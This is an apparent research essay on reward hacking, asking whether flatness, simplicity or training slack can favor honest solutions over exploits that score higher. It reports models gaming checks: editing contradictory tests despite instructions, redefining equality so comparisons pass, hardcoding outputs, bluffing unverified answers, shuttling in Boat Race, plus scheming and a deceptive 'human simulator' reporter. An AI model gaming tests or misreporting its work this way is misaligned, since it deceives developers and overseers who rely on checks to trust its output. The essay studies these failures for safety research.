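A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), compares the policy that maximizes the proxy with a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs if the proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, but the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. By this standard, the conditional exploiter would not count as reward hacking if training had also improved its honest work, since its true return would be higher than at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead derives conditions under which following the gradient raises the checker's reward while making correct answers rarer.

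Experiments confirm that a positive return gap does not guarantee that a model will learn the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on their arithmetic task without first showing them any hacks. On problems the models could not solve, rewriting the check would have earned all eight more reward than honest work, but only two learned to cheat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports hacking rates of up to 100% with standard training on three tasks. Adding a penalty for changes in how the model predicts the text of the prompt kept the rates under 3%, without changing the reward or the environment.

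### Boat Race, an exact tie

In Boat Race, another game by Leike and colleagues, the exploit earns no more than the intended behavior. The agent should sail a boat clockwise around a small square track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses 1 for every step. It can also collect the 3 points by stepping back and forth across a single arrow tile, which earns "the same amount of reward" as sailing around the track.

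In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the exploit only ties with sailing laps. The board has four arrow tiles alternating with four plain corners, and the boat starts in a corner. A boat sailing laps enters an arrow tile, then a corner, and keeps alternating, so its rewards are +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. A boat that exploits the reward by shuttling between the starting corner and the first arrow tile gets the same sequence, so the return gap is zero for any number of steps and any discount factor.

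Training still finds the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them ended up shuttling. Episodes lasted 50 steps, so either behavior could earn at most 25. (The paper lists a maximum of about 50, which fits the original game's 100 steps.) The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22, while their hidden score for progress around the track was near zero. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed laps without training on the game and earned 24.07, slightly more than the trained models earned by shuttling. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that a small network trained on the same proxy also learns the exploit on its own. The paper's experiment trained on the true score instead, because it needed well-behaved policies to start from.

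Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to their models finding the back-and-forth move at once and never sampling a full lap. Imperfect play may also have favored the back-and-forth move, because the two behaviors earn equal reward only when both are flawless. A boat that sails laps but wastes five of its 50 moves bumping into walls earns 19, while a boat that moves back and forth without a mistake earns 25. This comparison also makes the proxy hackable by the formal definition. Since the best versions of the two behaviors have equal returns, flatness or volume could have decided between them, but neither paper compared their basins.

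### Tests that only cheating can pass

At the other extreme, honest work earns no reward. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes problems from two coding benchmarks and changes their tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A correct program must fail, so h is zero on every task and the return gap equals the exploit's success rate. The models could read and edit the tests, but they were told not to edit them and to stop if they found an error.

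GPT-5 passed, and therefore cheated on, 76% of tasks in the one-off version of SWE-bench, whose problems come from real software projects, and 54% in the conflicting version. It cheated on only 2.9% of tasks in the one-off version of LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles. When the model cheated by editing a test, it ignored an explicit instruction. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 also used subtler methods, such as redefining the equality operator so that every comparison returned true.

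Small changes to the set-up greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating, even though the tests rewarded cheating just as much. On the conflicting version of LiveCodeBench, stricter instructions lowered its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting version of SWE-bench, letting the model end the task by flagging it for a human lowered the rate from 54% to 9%. But o3 still cheated on 33% of the LiveCodeBench tasks under the strictest instructions, and the option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

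Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, whose behavior depends on all their earlier training, so the rates do not show how a given return gap affects behavior during training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closer by comparing two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses impossible tests for training. Its environment has 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a program can pass by hardcoding the expected outputs or by exiting before any test runs. The control runs use a version with these loopholes closed.

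### Harder tasks reopen the gap

If exploits earn more reward only when honest work fails, models should cheat more on harder tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this with text games in which they planted ways to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the solution. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling it more. Five models each played ten games at each of five difficulty levels. For most models and games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. On the full benchmark of 21 games, 12 models cheated in 17.2% of three-game sessions on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

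These models had also already finished training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that the model could exploit. In most runs, the weaker check called a test function that the model could write itself. A successful hack therefore earned 3.5, the same as a correct solution and 3 more than a program that only compiled.

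Deng and colleagues measured when hacking first appeared in at least half of the attempts. This happened earlier when training began with problems the model could already solve than it did with many other orders. They suggest that this order grouped the hard problems late in training, when few correct attempts remained to compete with the hacks. Orders chosen with the help of a simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones. All of these orders used the same problems, so they started with the same average return gap over the whole set. But training responds to the gap on the tasks it is currently sampling, and that gap changes as the model learns.

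Harder tasks can also make the exploit harder to carry out. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the arithmetic task, then tested it on programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the model cheated in 38% on HumanEval, where the problems are fairly simple, and in 14% on harder LeetCode problems. The team suggests that hacks are more difficult to carry out on the LeetCode problems. The coding example assumed that the exploit works on 98% of tasks regardless of difficulty. That assumption is reasonable for overwriting a test script, which takes the same effort for any problem, but less reasonable for an exploit that depends on the problem itself.

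### Varying what the exploit pays

All these studies compare tasks or models. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides a more direct test by keeping the task fixed and changing the reward. It damages the checker in seven ways, each affecting one stage of the reward calculation, and compares the results with training on an exact reward. One checker that accepted too many answers reduced the true reward in every repeated run, and a second such checker did even more damage. Accepting wrong answers creates a positive return gap where honest work fails.

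Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, vary the reward. Suppose a model must say whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which no test can fully confirm. "Correct" earns b without being checked, and "buggy" earns r if the input is valid. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding valid inputs. The return gap on buggy programs is b − pr, so the two answers tie when pr/b is 1.

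Experiments tested this threshold with two code models, with school mathematics problems where "I don't know" was the unchecked answer, and most thoroughly with logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A "yes" earns a reward without proof, while a "no" earns one only with a complete and valid list of everything that does follow. A run counted as collapsed if, by the end, the model gave the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Most runs clearly below 1 did, but some just below 1 did not, because the model's success rate rose during training.

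Improving a model's honest skill beforehand also helped, as the return gap calculation predicts. Extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists raised one model's success rate from 66% to 77%. All three runs of the improved model then stayed honest at a payoff where all three runs of the original model had failed to.

Raising the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. When pr/b reached 3, the two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time. Calling a correct program "buggy" earned nothing, since no valid example exists, so the models had moved toward an answer with lower reward. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that the same parameters produce the answers for buggy and correct programs, so the strong push toward "buggy" on buggy programs carried over to correct ones. Predictions based on each task's return gap can therefore be wrong for some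 tasks.

To test how much a small gap matters, one experiment replaced the checker with a lottery that paid for honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better work no longer earned more, so the gap stayed fixed. With pr/b at 0.95, all four runs under the real checker dipped toward bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four runs under the lottery collapsed. A bluff that paid about 5% more was enough to cause the collapse, although training on the puzzles where "yes" was the right answer also pushed the model toward bluffing early on. The experiment did not measure the flatness or volume of either solution, so it cannot show whether a large difference in geometry would have outweighed the 5% difference in reward.

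## Tie-breaker, trade-off or constraint: what geometry can do once scores differ

In the lottery experiment, the bluff scored slightly higher than the honest solution. Whether training could still have settled on the honest solution if it had been flatter depends on how flatness affects training. Flatness could act as a tie-breaker, a trade-off or a constraint. All three lead to the same result when two solutions score equally, but to different results when one scores higher.

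Let R be a solution's return and S its sharpness, so a flatter solution has a lower S.

- Tie-breaker: training ends at the solution with the highest R. If several solutions share the highest R, it ends at the one with the lowest S.
- Trade-off: training ends at the solution with the highest R − μS, where μ is a positive number that sets how much return one unit of sharpness cancels.
- Constraint: training ends at the solution with the highest R among those whose S does not exceed a limit, S_max.

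Basin volume can have the same roles, with a small volume counting against a solution as high sharpness does here.

### Raising the exploit's return from a tie

Suppose the coding agent's intended solution has a return of 0.80 and a sharpness of 1, and the exploit has a sharpness of 11. Let S_max be 5 and μ be 0.01, so the difference in sharpness is worth 0.10 of return. The table uses these invented numbers to show where training ends as the exploit's return rises.

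| Exploit's advantage in return | Tie-breaker | Trade-off | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | intended | intended | intended |
| 0.01 | exploit | intended | intended |
| 0.09 | exploit | intended | intended |
| 0.18 | exploit | exploit | intended |

The tie-breaker favors the intended solution only in the first row. If the exploit scored even one millionth higher, the tie-breaker would have no effect, no matter how flat the intended solution is. The trade-off favors the intended solution until the exploit's advantage reaches μ times the difference in sharpness, which is 0.10 here. The constraint excludes the exploit in every row, and would still exclude it if the exploit passed every test and honest work passed none.

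A limit on sharpness has no direct connection to honesty, so the constraint works here only because the limit falls between the sharpness values of the two solutions. If the exploit had a sharpness of 4, the constraint would allow both solutions and would not separate them even if their scores were equal. If the intended solution had a sharpness of 6, the constraint would exclude it as well.

Flatness could plausibly play each role in real training. In the Bayesian odds given earlier, volume trades off against loss, because a large enough difference in loss can cancel any ratio of volumes. The odds shift gradually, so the threshold is the point where they are even. Flatness acts as a kind of constraint in gradient descent with large steps, which cannot settle in a very narrow valley. To apply this to reward hacking, we need to know which role flatness plays in real training and, if it is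 a trade-off, how large a difference in return it can offset.

### When a penalty acts like a limit

Trade-offs and constraints are easy to confuse because they often select the same solution. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) notes that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is equivalent to a hard limit on their overall size. The strength of the penalty determines the limit.

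The limit that matches a given penalty depends on the scores. In the table, a penalty of 0.01 per unit of sharpness and a limit of 5 lead to the same choice until the exploit's score advantage passes 0.10. Beyond that, only a limit of 11 or more would match the penalty's choice. One can therefore tell the roles apart by keeping the training method fixed and raising the exploit's score.

A limit on sharpness can also select a solution that no sharpness penalty would. For example, an agent that cheats on a random 28% of tasks has a return of 0.85 and an assumed sharpness of 6, while the full exploit has a return of 0.98. The partial exploit beats the intended solution only if the penalty weight μ is below 0.01, and it beats the full exploit only if μ is above 0.026, so no penalty selects it. A limit of 8, however, excludes the full exploit and leaves the partial one with the highest return.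 A constraint can therefore replace a severe exploit with a milder one rather than with the intended solution.

### Properties that raise reward and "extra criteria"

Carlsmith draws a related distinction in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Some arguments about which model training will produce appeal to properties such as simplicity or speed. These properties could be "contributors to reward", which matter only because they help a model score higher, or "extra criteria", which affect the outcome in addition to reward.

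Simplicity could contribute to reward or be a separate criterion. Carlsmith suggests that a simpler algorithm uses fewer parameters, leaving more for the rest of the network to use to earn reward. But if randomly initialized networks already tend to compute simple functions, as Mingard and colleagues found, training starts with a preference for simplicity before it has optimized for any reward.

A preference for simpler goals can have a much smaller effect when it works by freeing parameters to raise return than when it is a separate criterion. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. If a trillion-parameter model spends at most 1% of its parameters on 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model's capacity. But a scheming model would still need the concept of honesty to understand its training,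 so it would save only on how its goal refers to the concept, which Carlsmith puts at no more than about 50 parameters. That seems too few to make up for a return gap of 0.18. A separate criterion would not be limited in this way, because its effect does not depend on how much return the spare parameters can add.

Flatness could also contribute to reward. Training noise keeps moving the parameters around a solution, and this lowers return more when the solution is sharp. Suppose it lowers the exploit's average return from 0.98 to 0.77 and the intended solution's from 0.80 to 0.79. The intended solution then has the higher average return during training, even though the exploit's best return is higher. This trade-off between best return and flatness requires no separate preference for flatness, because the relevant return gap is between the noisy policies run during training.

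If a property matters only through its contribution to reward, comparing rewards is enough to predict the outcome, apart from noise and imprecise selection. The prediction is less certain if selection also uses criteria beyond reward. Carlsmith notes that such criteria can sometimes favor a model that fits the training data worse, just as scientists sometimes prefer a simpler theory to one with a better fit, and that would be a trade-off. His example of a possible extra criterion is closer to a tie-breaker. Some networks reach zero training error while still doing badly on test data, then improve on the test data as training continues. Training error stays at zero throughout, so something else must account for the improvement.

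Carlsmith also describes a buyer who searches very hard for the cheapest house but has other, poorly understood criteria, which may only break ties or may matter more. To predict which house the buyer chooses, Carlsmith would look at the price. The equivalent for the coding agent would be to look at return first. Hubinger replied that one can hold the extra criteria fixed and ask which model gets the most reward, or hold the loss fixed and ask which model does best on the extra criteria. He argued that, with the right constants, these are two ways of asking the same question. Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes the distinction irrelevant. The partial exploiter above supports Carlsmith's doubt, because a limit on sharpness selects it and no fixed penalty does.

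Extra criteria may also be weaker than they look. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio. He says a very large training run might have more than a million. At the same rate, the volume ratio of 10^10,000 that Huang and colleagues estimated would take about 33,000 steps. But a step can halve the candidates only if their scores differ enough to separate them. When two solutions score almost the same, a large difference in volume may remain after many steps.

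### Slack

How closely training selects for small differences in score is a separate question. In *On "slack" in training*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how much room training leaves for behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares a low-slack process to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and a high-slack process to a firm where employees can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes make some money. He admits that he cannot define slack much more precisely.

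If training always ends at the highest-scoring solution, flatness can only break ties. When there is slack, meaning that training can also end at solutions with somewhat lower scores, flatness can influence which solution it reaches. The effect of a constraint doesn't depend on slack, because training cannot reach a solution that the constraint excludes, however strongly it optimizes for reward.

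Carlsmith guesses that reinforcement learning currently leaves more slack than pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text. If so, flatness can influence the outcome more in the stage where reward hacking occurs. He suspects that developers can reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. Doing so would also reduce whatever protection flatness provided.

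Low slack does not guarantee the intended goal either. If the only gold objects in training are coins, a model that collects anything gold earns as much as one that collects only coins, so even perfect selection for reward leaves the choice to a tie-breaker. Developers can separate the two models by adding gold cupcakes to the training environment, which changes the tasks but not the amount of slack.

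Carlsmith leans toward wanting less slack, because less slack makes the resulting model easier to predict. He warns that relying on slack for alignment looks like wishful thinking, since a model that is free to depart from maximum reward won't necessarily depart in the direction its designers want. He mentions one possible answer, which is that a policy such as "just be honest" may be simpler or more natural than the alternatives. An appeal to flatness would be the same kind of argument, and would need evidence that honest solutions are flatter.

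### Stopping at "good enough"

Developers can also create ties deliberately by accepting any solution whose score passes a threshold. Suppose training treats all returns of at least 0.75 as equally successful. An intended solution with a return of 0.80 then ties with an exploit at 0.98, and if flatness breaks ties, the flatter one is chosen regardless of the exploit's higher return. Chiang and colleagues used this kind of threshold in their guess-and-check experiments.

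The threshold must be low enough for honest work to pass. At 0.90, only the exploit qualifies. The right level also depends on the tasks. If the designers introduce harder tasks and the honest pass rate falls to 0.60, only the exploit passes a threshold of 0.75, where the two solutions used to tie. Designers who cannot tell real passes from false ones will struggle to know how high an honest agent could score.

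A threshold set relative to the best known score protects the intended solution less reliably than a fixed one. If training accepts any solution within 0.10 of the best return, an intended solution that scores 0.80 qualifies when the exploit scores 0.89 but not when it scores 0.98. Like the trade-off in the table, this rule stops protecting the intended solution once the return gap exceeds 0.10.

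Stopping early also keeps the first acceptable solution that training reaches, without comparing it with the others. Training may reach that solution first because it is quick to learn, not because it is flat. If the agent discovers how to overwrite the test script before it becomes good at repairs, stopping at 0.75 leaves it with the exploit.

### Mislabeled data: a memorizer with the better score

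Classification with correct labels cannot show whether flatness acts as a tie-breaker, a trade-off or a constraint, because networks that generalize and networks that memorize get the same training score. Adding wrong labels breaks the tie. If 35% of the training labels are wrong, a network that follows the true rule agrees with only about 65% of them, while one that also memorizes the wrong labels can reach 100%. The memorizing network then has a strictly better training score, as the exploit does in reinforcement learning.

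In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced every label with a random one. On CIFAR-10, a network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, another network learned 95.20% of the random labels. The team had not adjusted the training settings for random labels, and learning them took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones.

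*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result challenged classical theory. If training could reach only simple solutions, networks would have high training error on random labels. They fit the labels instead, which rules out a constraint strict enough to prevent memorization in these networks. The result is consistent with both a tie-breaker and a trade-off. When all the labels are random, no rule does better than chance, so memorizing raises CIFAR-10 training accuracy by about 90 percentage points. That gain could outweigh a strong preference for flat or simple solutions.

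Explicit penalties had mixed effects. Weight decay reduced the share of random ImageNet labels learned from 95.20% to 87.81%. With both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the share was 91.18%. On CIFAR-10, most networks still fit the random labels perfectly with weight decay, but AlexNet, an older image network, failed to learn them. The ImageNet results look like a weak trade-off. AlexNet's failure could come from a strong trade-off or a constraint, and testing a single strength of weight decay cannot show which.

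Zhang and colleagues also show that flatness cannot always break a tie. A linear model with at least as many parameters as training examples can fit them exactly in infinitely many ways, and the Hessian is the same at every exact fit, so all of them are equally flat. Gradient descent from zero still converges to the fit with the smallest weights, but small weights do not reliably predict low test error either. On MNIST, preprocessing the images raised the size of this solution's weights from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

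### The clean pattern first, the wrong labels later

When some labels are wrong, learning the rule can compete with memorizing the exceptions during training. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The network first learned to predict the true labels, even for many mislabeled images, but later memorized the wrong ones.

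Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the difference between the network's predicted probability and the given label. Early in training, these differences are similar for all examples, so the correctly labeled majority determines the gradient's overall direction. But suppose the network becomes 99% confident of the true label on each of 100 images, 40 of which are mislabeled. The 60 correctly labeled images now have an error of 0.01 each, or 0.6 in total. The 40 mislabeled images have an error of almost 1 each, or about 40 in total, so they dominate the gradient.

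Liu and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs in a linear model with almost as many dimensions as training examples. Gradient descent first gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabeled examples, then memorizes all the wrong labels if training continues forever. The clean solution is only temporary, so in Carlsmith's terms the process has a lot of slack early and eventually none.

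Stopping early can therefore preserve the clean solution, as a good-enough threshold would. This works because the model learns the true rule first, which depends on correct labels being in the majority. Nothing guarantees that order for the coding agent, and the models trained on Boat Race found the exploit first.

The team also added a term to the loss so that the network could keep training without memorizing. The term rewards agreement with a running average of the network's earlier predictions, which came mostly from the clean stage. Test accuracy rose from 81.88% to 89.15% with 40% of the labels flipped, and from 53.82% to 73.86% with 80% flipped. This is a trade-off with an adjustable weight, but the weight applies to agreement with earlier predictions, not to flatness.

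### Giving up training accuracy to follow the rule

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of a trade-off in *To grok or not to grok*. They trained a two-layer network to add two numbers modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97). The network trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs, and 35% of those training pairs had random answers instead of the correct ones. They varied the strength of weight decay.

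| Weight decay | Wrong answers memorized | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all | near 100% | near 100% |
| 5 | some | between 65% and 100% | near 100% |
| 15 | none | about 65% | near 100% |
| 20 | none | near chance | near chance |

Without weight decay, the network learned the rule and memorized the exceptions. It resembles the conditional exploiter, which works honestly where it can and cheats on the rest. A network that memorized everything and learned no rule would have had the same training accuracy. Training produced the tied solution that included the rule, except with very little data or very many wrong answers, when it produced pure memorization. A network that followed only the rule would have scored about 35 points lower in training, and training without weight decay did not produce one.

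A weight decay of 15 reversed this outcome. The network gave the true answers even for the training examples with wrong ones, which lowered its training accuracy by about 35 points. Its training and test accuracy both became high at first, then it unlearned the wrong answers and its training accuracy fell suddenly. A tie-breaker could not cause this, because the network had already reached a higher-scoring solution and then left it.

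A trade-off can be partial. With a penalty strength of 5, the network kept some exceptions and dropped others, as an agent might keep the exploit for only some tasks. At 20, the network learned the rule and then lost it, because the penalty shrank its weights toward zero. A penalty only a little stronger than the one that removes the unwanted solution can therefore remove the wanted one too.

Doshi and colleagues could also identify what different neurons did. Neurons with regular, wave-like weights carried out the addition, while neurons with irregular weights stored the exceptions. As the irregular neurons were removed one by one, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers, but its accuracy on the correct ones stayed high. Weight decay and dropout made almost all the neurons regular. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, left the irregular neurons in place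 but reduced their output.

None of these methods directly favors flatness, though dropout comes closest, and the team did not measure sharpness. In a wide network, several regular neurons can do the same job, so the rule survives when dropout deletes some of them, but memorized exceptions do not. Under dropout, this robustness directly lowers the training loss, which makes it a contributor to reward in Carlsmith's sense. Smaller training batches, which add noise, also left more wrong answers unlearned without any explicit penalty. But these effects vary with the network's design. Dropout mostly stopped a small transformer and a three-layer network from learning either the rule or the exceptions, and only weight decay removed all the memorization in these networks.

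### Errors that follow a pattern

Random wrong labels have to be memorized one at a time, whereas human mistakes often follow a pattern that a model can learn. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each plan. Some plans would tamper with the camera, so the designers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on answers that people gave after watching the videos.

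Two kinds of reporter could do well. A direct translator answers from the system's internal information about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that answer. If the training data contains no human mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers on it and have the same loss. If it does contain mistakes, the human simulator copies them and fits the data better. For example, if 50 of 10,000 answers are wrong in predictable ways, the direct translator matches 99.5% of the answers and the human simulator matches all of them.

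Christiano and colleagues mostly set human error aside and study the tie between the honest reporter and the human simulator, partly because they expect that case to be hard enough. They argue that if training favors the honest reporter when the data are perfect, it will also do so when the data contain a small amount of error, which they call a "margin of error". This requires a trade-off in which the preference for honesty can outweigh a small difference in score. If the preference were only a tie-breaker, the margin would be zero, and training would select the human simulator as soon as it copied one human mistake.

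They also suggest ways to stay within the margin. Another AI system could point out where a person's judgment might be wrong, and designers could recheck training examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. A reporter that needs less data would also help, since it is easier to collect 10,000 answers without a mistake than a billion. Progress on the wider problem has been limited. In tests described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, researchers tried to steer language models toward truthful answers on tasks that people cannot supervise. Combining methods sometimes helped, but no technique reliably did well on all three challenges they built.

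Another suggestion is to treat small differences as ties. For each answer, the designers generate an alternative and penalize the original only if it is clearly worse. An honest answer that differs slightly from a person's answer then receives no penalty. This good-enough rule for single answers would not help the coding agent much, because the exploit's advantage comes from tasks where the honest attempt fails its tests outright, and a failed repair is clearly worse than a working one. The rule would help only if the judge could recognize that the exploit's pass was false.

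A trade-off between score and complexity also works better against random errors than patterned ones. Suppose that memorizing one random label improves the score by g and adds c to the complexity, which training penalizes at a rate of μ. Memorizing k labels raises the score by kg and the penalty by μkc. Since both grow in proportion to k, a penalty strong enough to remove one memorized label removes them all. A human simulator needs only one model of human judgment, with a fixed complexity C, to copy every mistake. Copying k mistakes raises its score by kg, but the penalty is only μC. An exploit such as overwriting the test script is similar, since one learned behavior earns reward on every task the agent cannot solve. For any fixed μ, training therefore favors the higher-scoring solution once there are enough mistakes or unsolved tasks.

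## How much reward a simpler solution can outweigh in Bayesian learning

In Bayesian learning, the amount of data determines the weight μ that complexity carries against score, and μ shrinks as data accumulate. A simpler solution can therefore be favored at first despite a lower return, but one with a higher return eventually overtakes it. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes this trade-off for large samples. Elliott and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning in January 2026. Their formula gives the largest gap in return that a given difference in complexity can outweigh.

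### From basin volume to free energy

In the Bayesian odds given earlier, each parameter setting is weighted by its prior probability times e^(−nL). The sum of these weights over a region is the region's total weight, Z. Its free energy is F = −log Z, using the natural logarithm, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

To see how F depends on n, take a region around a minimum w₀. A setting whose loss is higher than the minimum by ε has its weight cut by a factor of e^(nε). With 1,000 examples, an excess of 0.001 cuts the weight by a factor of about 2.7, and an excess of 0.01 cuts it by a factor of 22,000. Most of the weight therefore comes from settings whose loss is within roughly 1/n of the minimum. Because multiplying the tolerated excess by c multiplies the volume by c^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, the volume within 1/n of the minimum is proportional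 to n^(−λ). This gives

Z ≈ constant · e^(−nL(w₀)) · n^(−λ)

and, after taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant,

F ≈ n · L(w₀) + λ · log n

This is Watanabe's free energy formula. The first term is the cost of errors and the second is the cost of complexity.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of Elliott's co-authors, gives a simple example in his interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near a minimum is a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten parameters, λ is 5. If only eight parameters affect the loss, λ is 4. When every parameter matters, the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, an older rule for comparing statistical models. Neural networks have many parameters that duplicate or cancel one another. According to *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), Watanabe's version replaces the full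 parameter count with a smaller number of "true parameters".

### Replacing likelihood with regret

Reinforcement learning has no correct labels, so there is no probability of the labels to put into the posterior. Elliott and colleagues use regret instead. They borrow a principle from control theory, in which the probability of an outcome is proportional to e^(−cost), and define

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · e^(−n·Gₙ(w))

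Here φ is the prior, n is the number of trajectories and Gₙ(w) estimates the regret of the setting w. A trajectory is the record of one episode, including the agent's observations, actions and rewards.

The trajectories usually come from earlier versions of the agent, which behaved differently from w. The estimate corrects for this by giving more weight to trajectories that w is more likely to produce than the earlier agent was. If the earlier agent had a 10% chance of taking the recorded actions and w has a 50% chance, the trajectory counts five times. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the calculation uses only the probabilities that the two agents assign to the actions.

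Elliott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the free energy of a small region around a local minimum w₀ has the same form as before:

F ≈ n · Gₙ(w₀) + λ · log n

Here λ describes the landscape of regret instead of loss.

The main condition is that no possible trajectory earns more than the best expected return from the same starting point. A deterministic environment satisfies this if the network can represent an optimal policy, because a policy can then repeat any successful trajectory. Randomness can violate the condition. For example, if a faulty test passes at random half the time and the agent can't influence it, the best expected return is 0.5 but a lucky attempt earns 1. The January version required only that optimal policies almost always receive the optimal return. The revised version has a stricter condition. Edmund Lau, a colleague thanked in its acknowledgments,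 found an error in the original one.

A further condition applies to minima that are not the best available. When the parameters move slightly away from such a minimum, the mean squared change in the regret calculated from individual trajectories must be at most a constant times the rise in average regret. In reward hacking, this condition applies to the intended solution when an exploit gets more reward, because the intended solution then has regret above zero.

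A coding agent could violate this condition if a small change in its parameters made it solve one task more often and another less often, by equal amounts. Its average regret would stay the same, but the regret calculated from individual trajectories would change. This cannot happen at an optimum, because there are no failures to move from one task to another. Like the comparison of two bowls, the formula also assumes that the intended solution is a local minimum.

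### The critical sample size

Suppose that the exploit has a higher return than the intended solution but is also more complex. Let δG be the return gap and δλ the exploit's learning coefficient minus the intended solution's. With n trajectories, the exploit saves n · δG in regret and costs δλ · log n in complexity. The two solutions have equal free energy when these amounts match, which happens at a critical sample size n*:

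n* / log n* = δλ / δG

The posterior favors the intended solution below n* and the exploit above it. If δλ/δG is less than about 2.7, the equation has no solution and the posterior favors the exploit at every n. The exploit's advantage in regret grows in proportion to n, while its complexity penalty grows only with log n, so enough data will always favor the exploit.

Rearranging the equation shows how much return simplicity can outweigh:

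largest return gap outweighed = δλ · (log n) / n

The weight on complexity, μ, is therefore (log n)/n, which is about 0.007 with 1,000 trajectories and 0.000014 with a million. *A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) compares sample size to inverse temperature, so adding data is like cooling a physical system.

If the two solutions have the same return, δG is zero, there is no n*, and the posterior favors the simpler solution however much data there is. Simplicity in Bayesian learning is therefore a trade-off against return when data are limited and becomes closer to a tie-breaker as data accumulate, but it is never a constraint.

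### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a small game. A mouse moves around an 11-by-11 grid and earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, discounted by the number of steps it takes. In the main runs, the discount factor was 0.98. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The game has only 14,520 possible states, so the team could calculate the regret of any policy exactly.

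They trained a 15-layer image network on this game with a standard reinforcement learning method, starting from 25 different random seeds. In 23 of the runs, the mouse passed through three phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimated learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
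| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret dropped sharply at each change of phase while the estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts. A statistical test ruled out a straight-line relationship between complexity and regret across the three phases, so the complexity estimates were not just regret in different units. The overall size of the weights grew steadily, without such steps.

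The team estimated each coefficient by taking a random walk through parameter space from a trained network, with one pull toward low regret and another toward the starting point to keep the walk nearby. The estimate is the average rise in regret during this walk, multiplied by a constant (here 1,000). A coefficient of 329 therefore means that regret rose by an average of 0.33, which is large in a game where the maximum reward is 1. The walk had moved well away from the minimum, whereas the theory defines λ by how regret behaves very close to it.

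The values also depend on the setup. In the January version, the estimates were 31, 107 and 562. Those runs used a different discount factor, placed the cheese at random more often, and gave the network its previous action as an extra input. The phases were in the same order, but the difference between the last two was more than twice as large.

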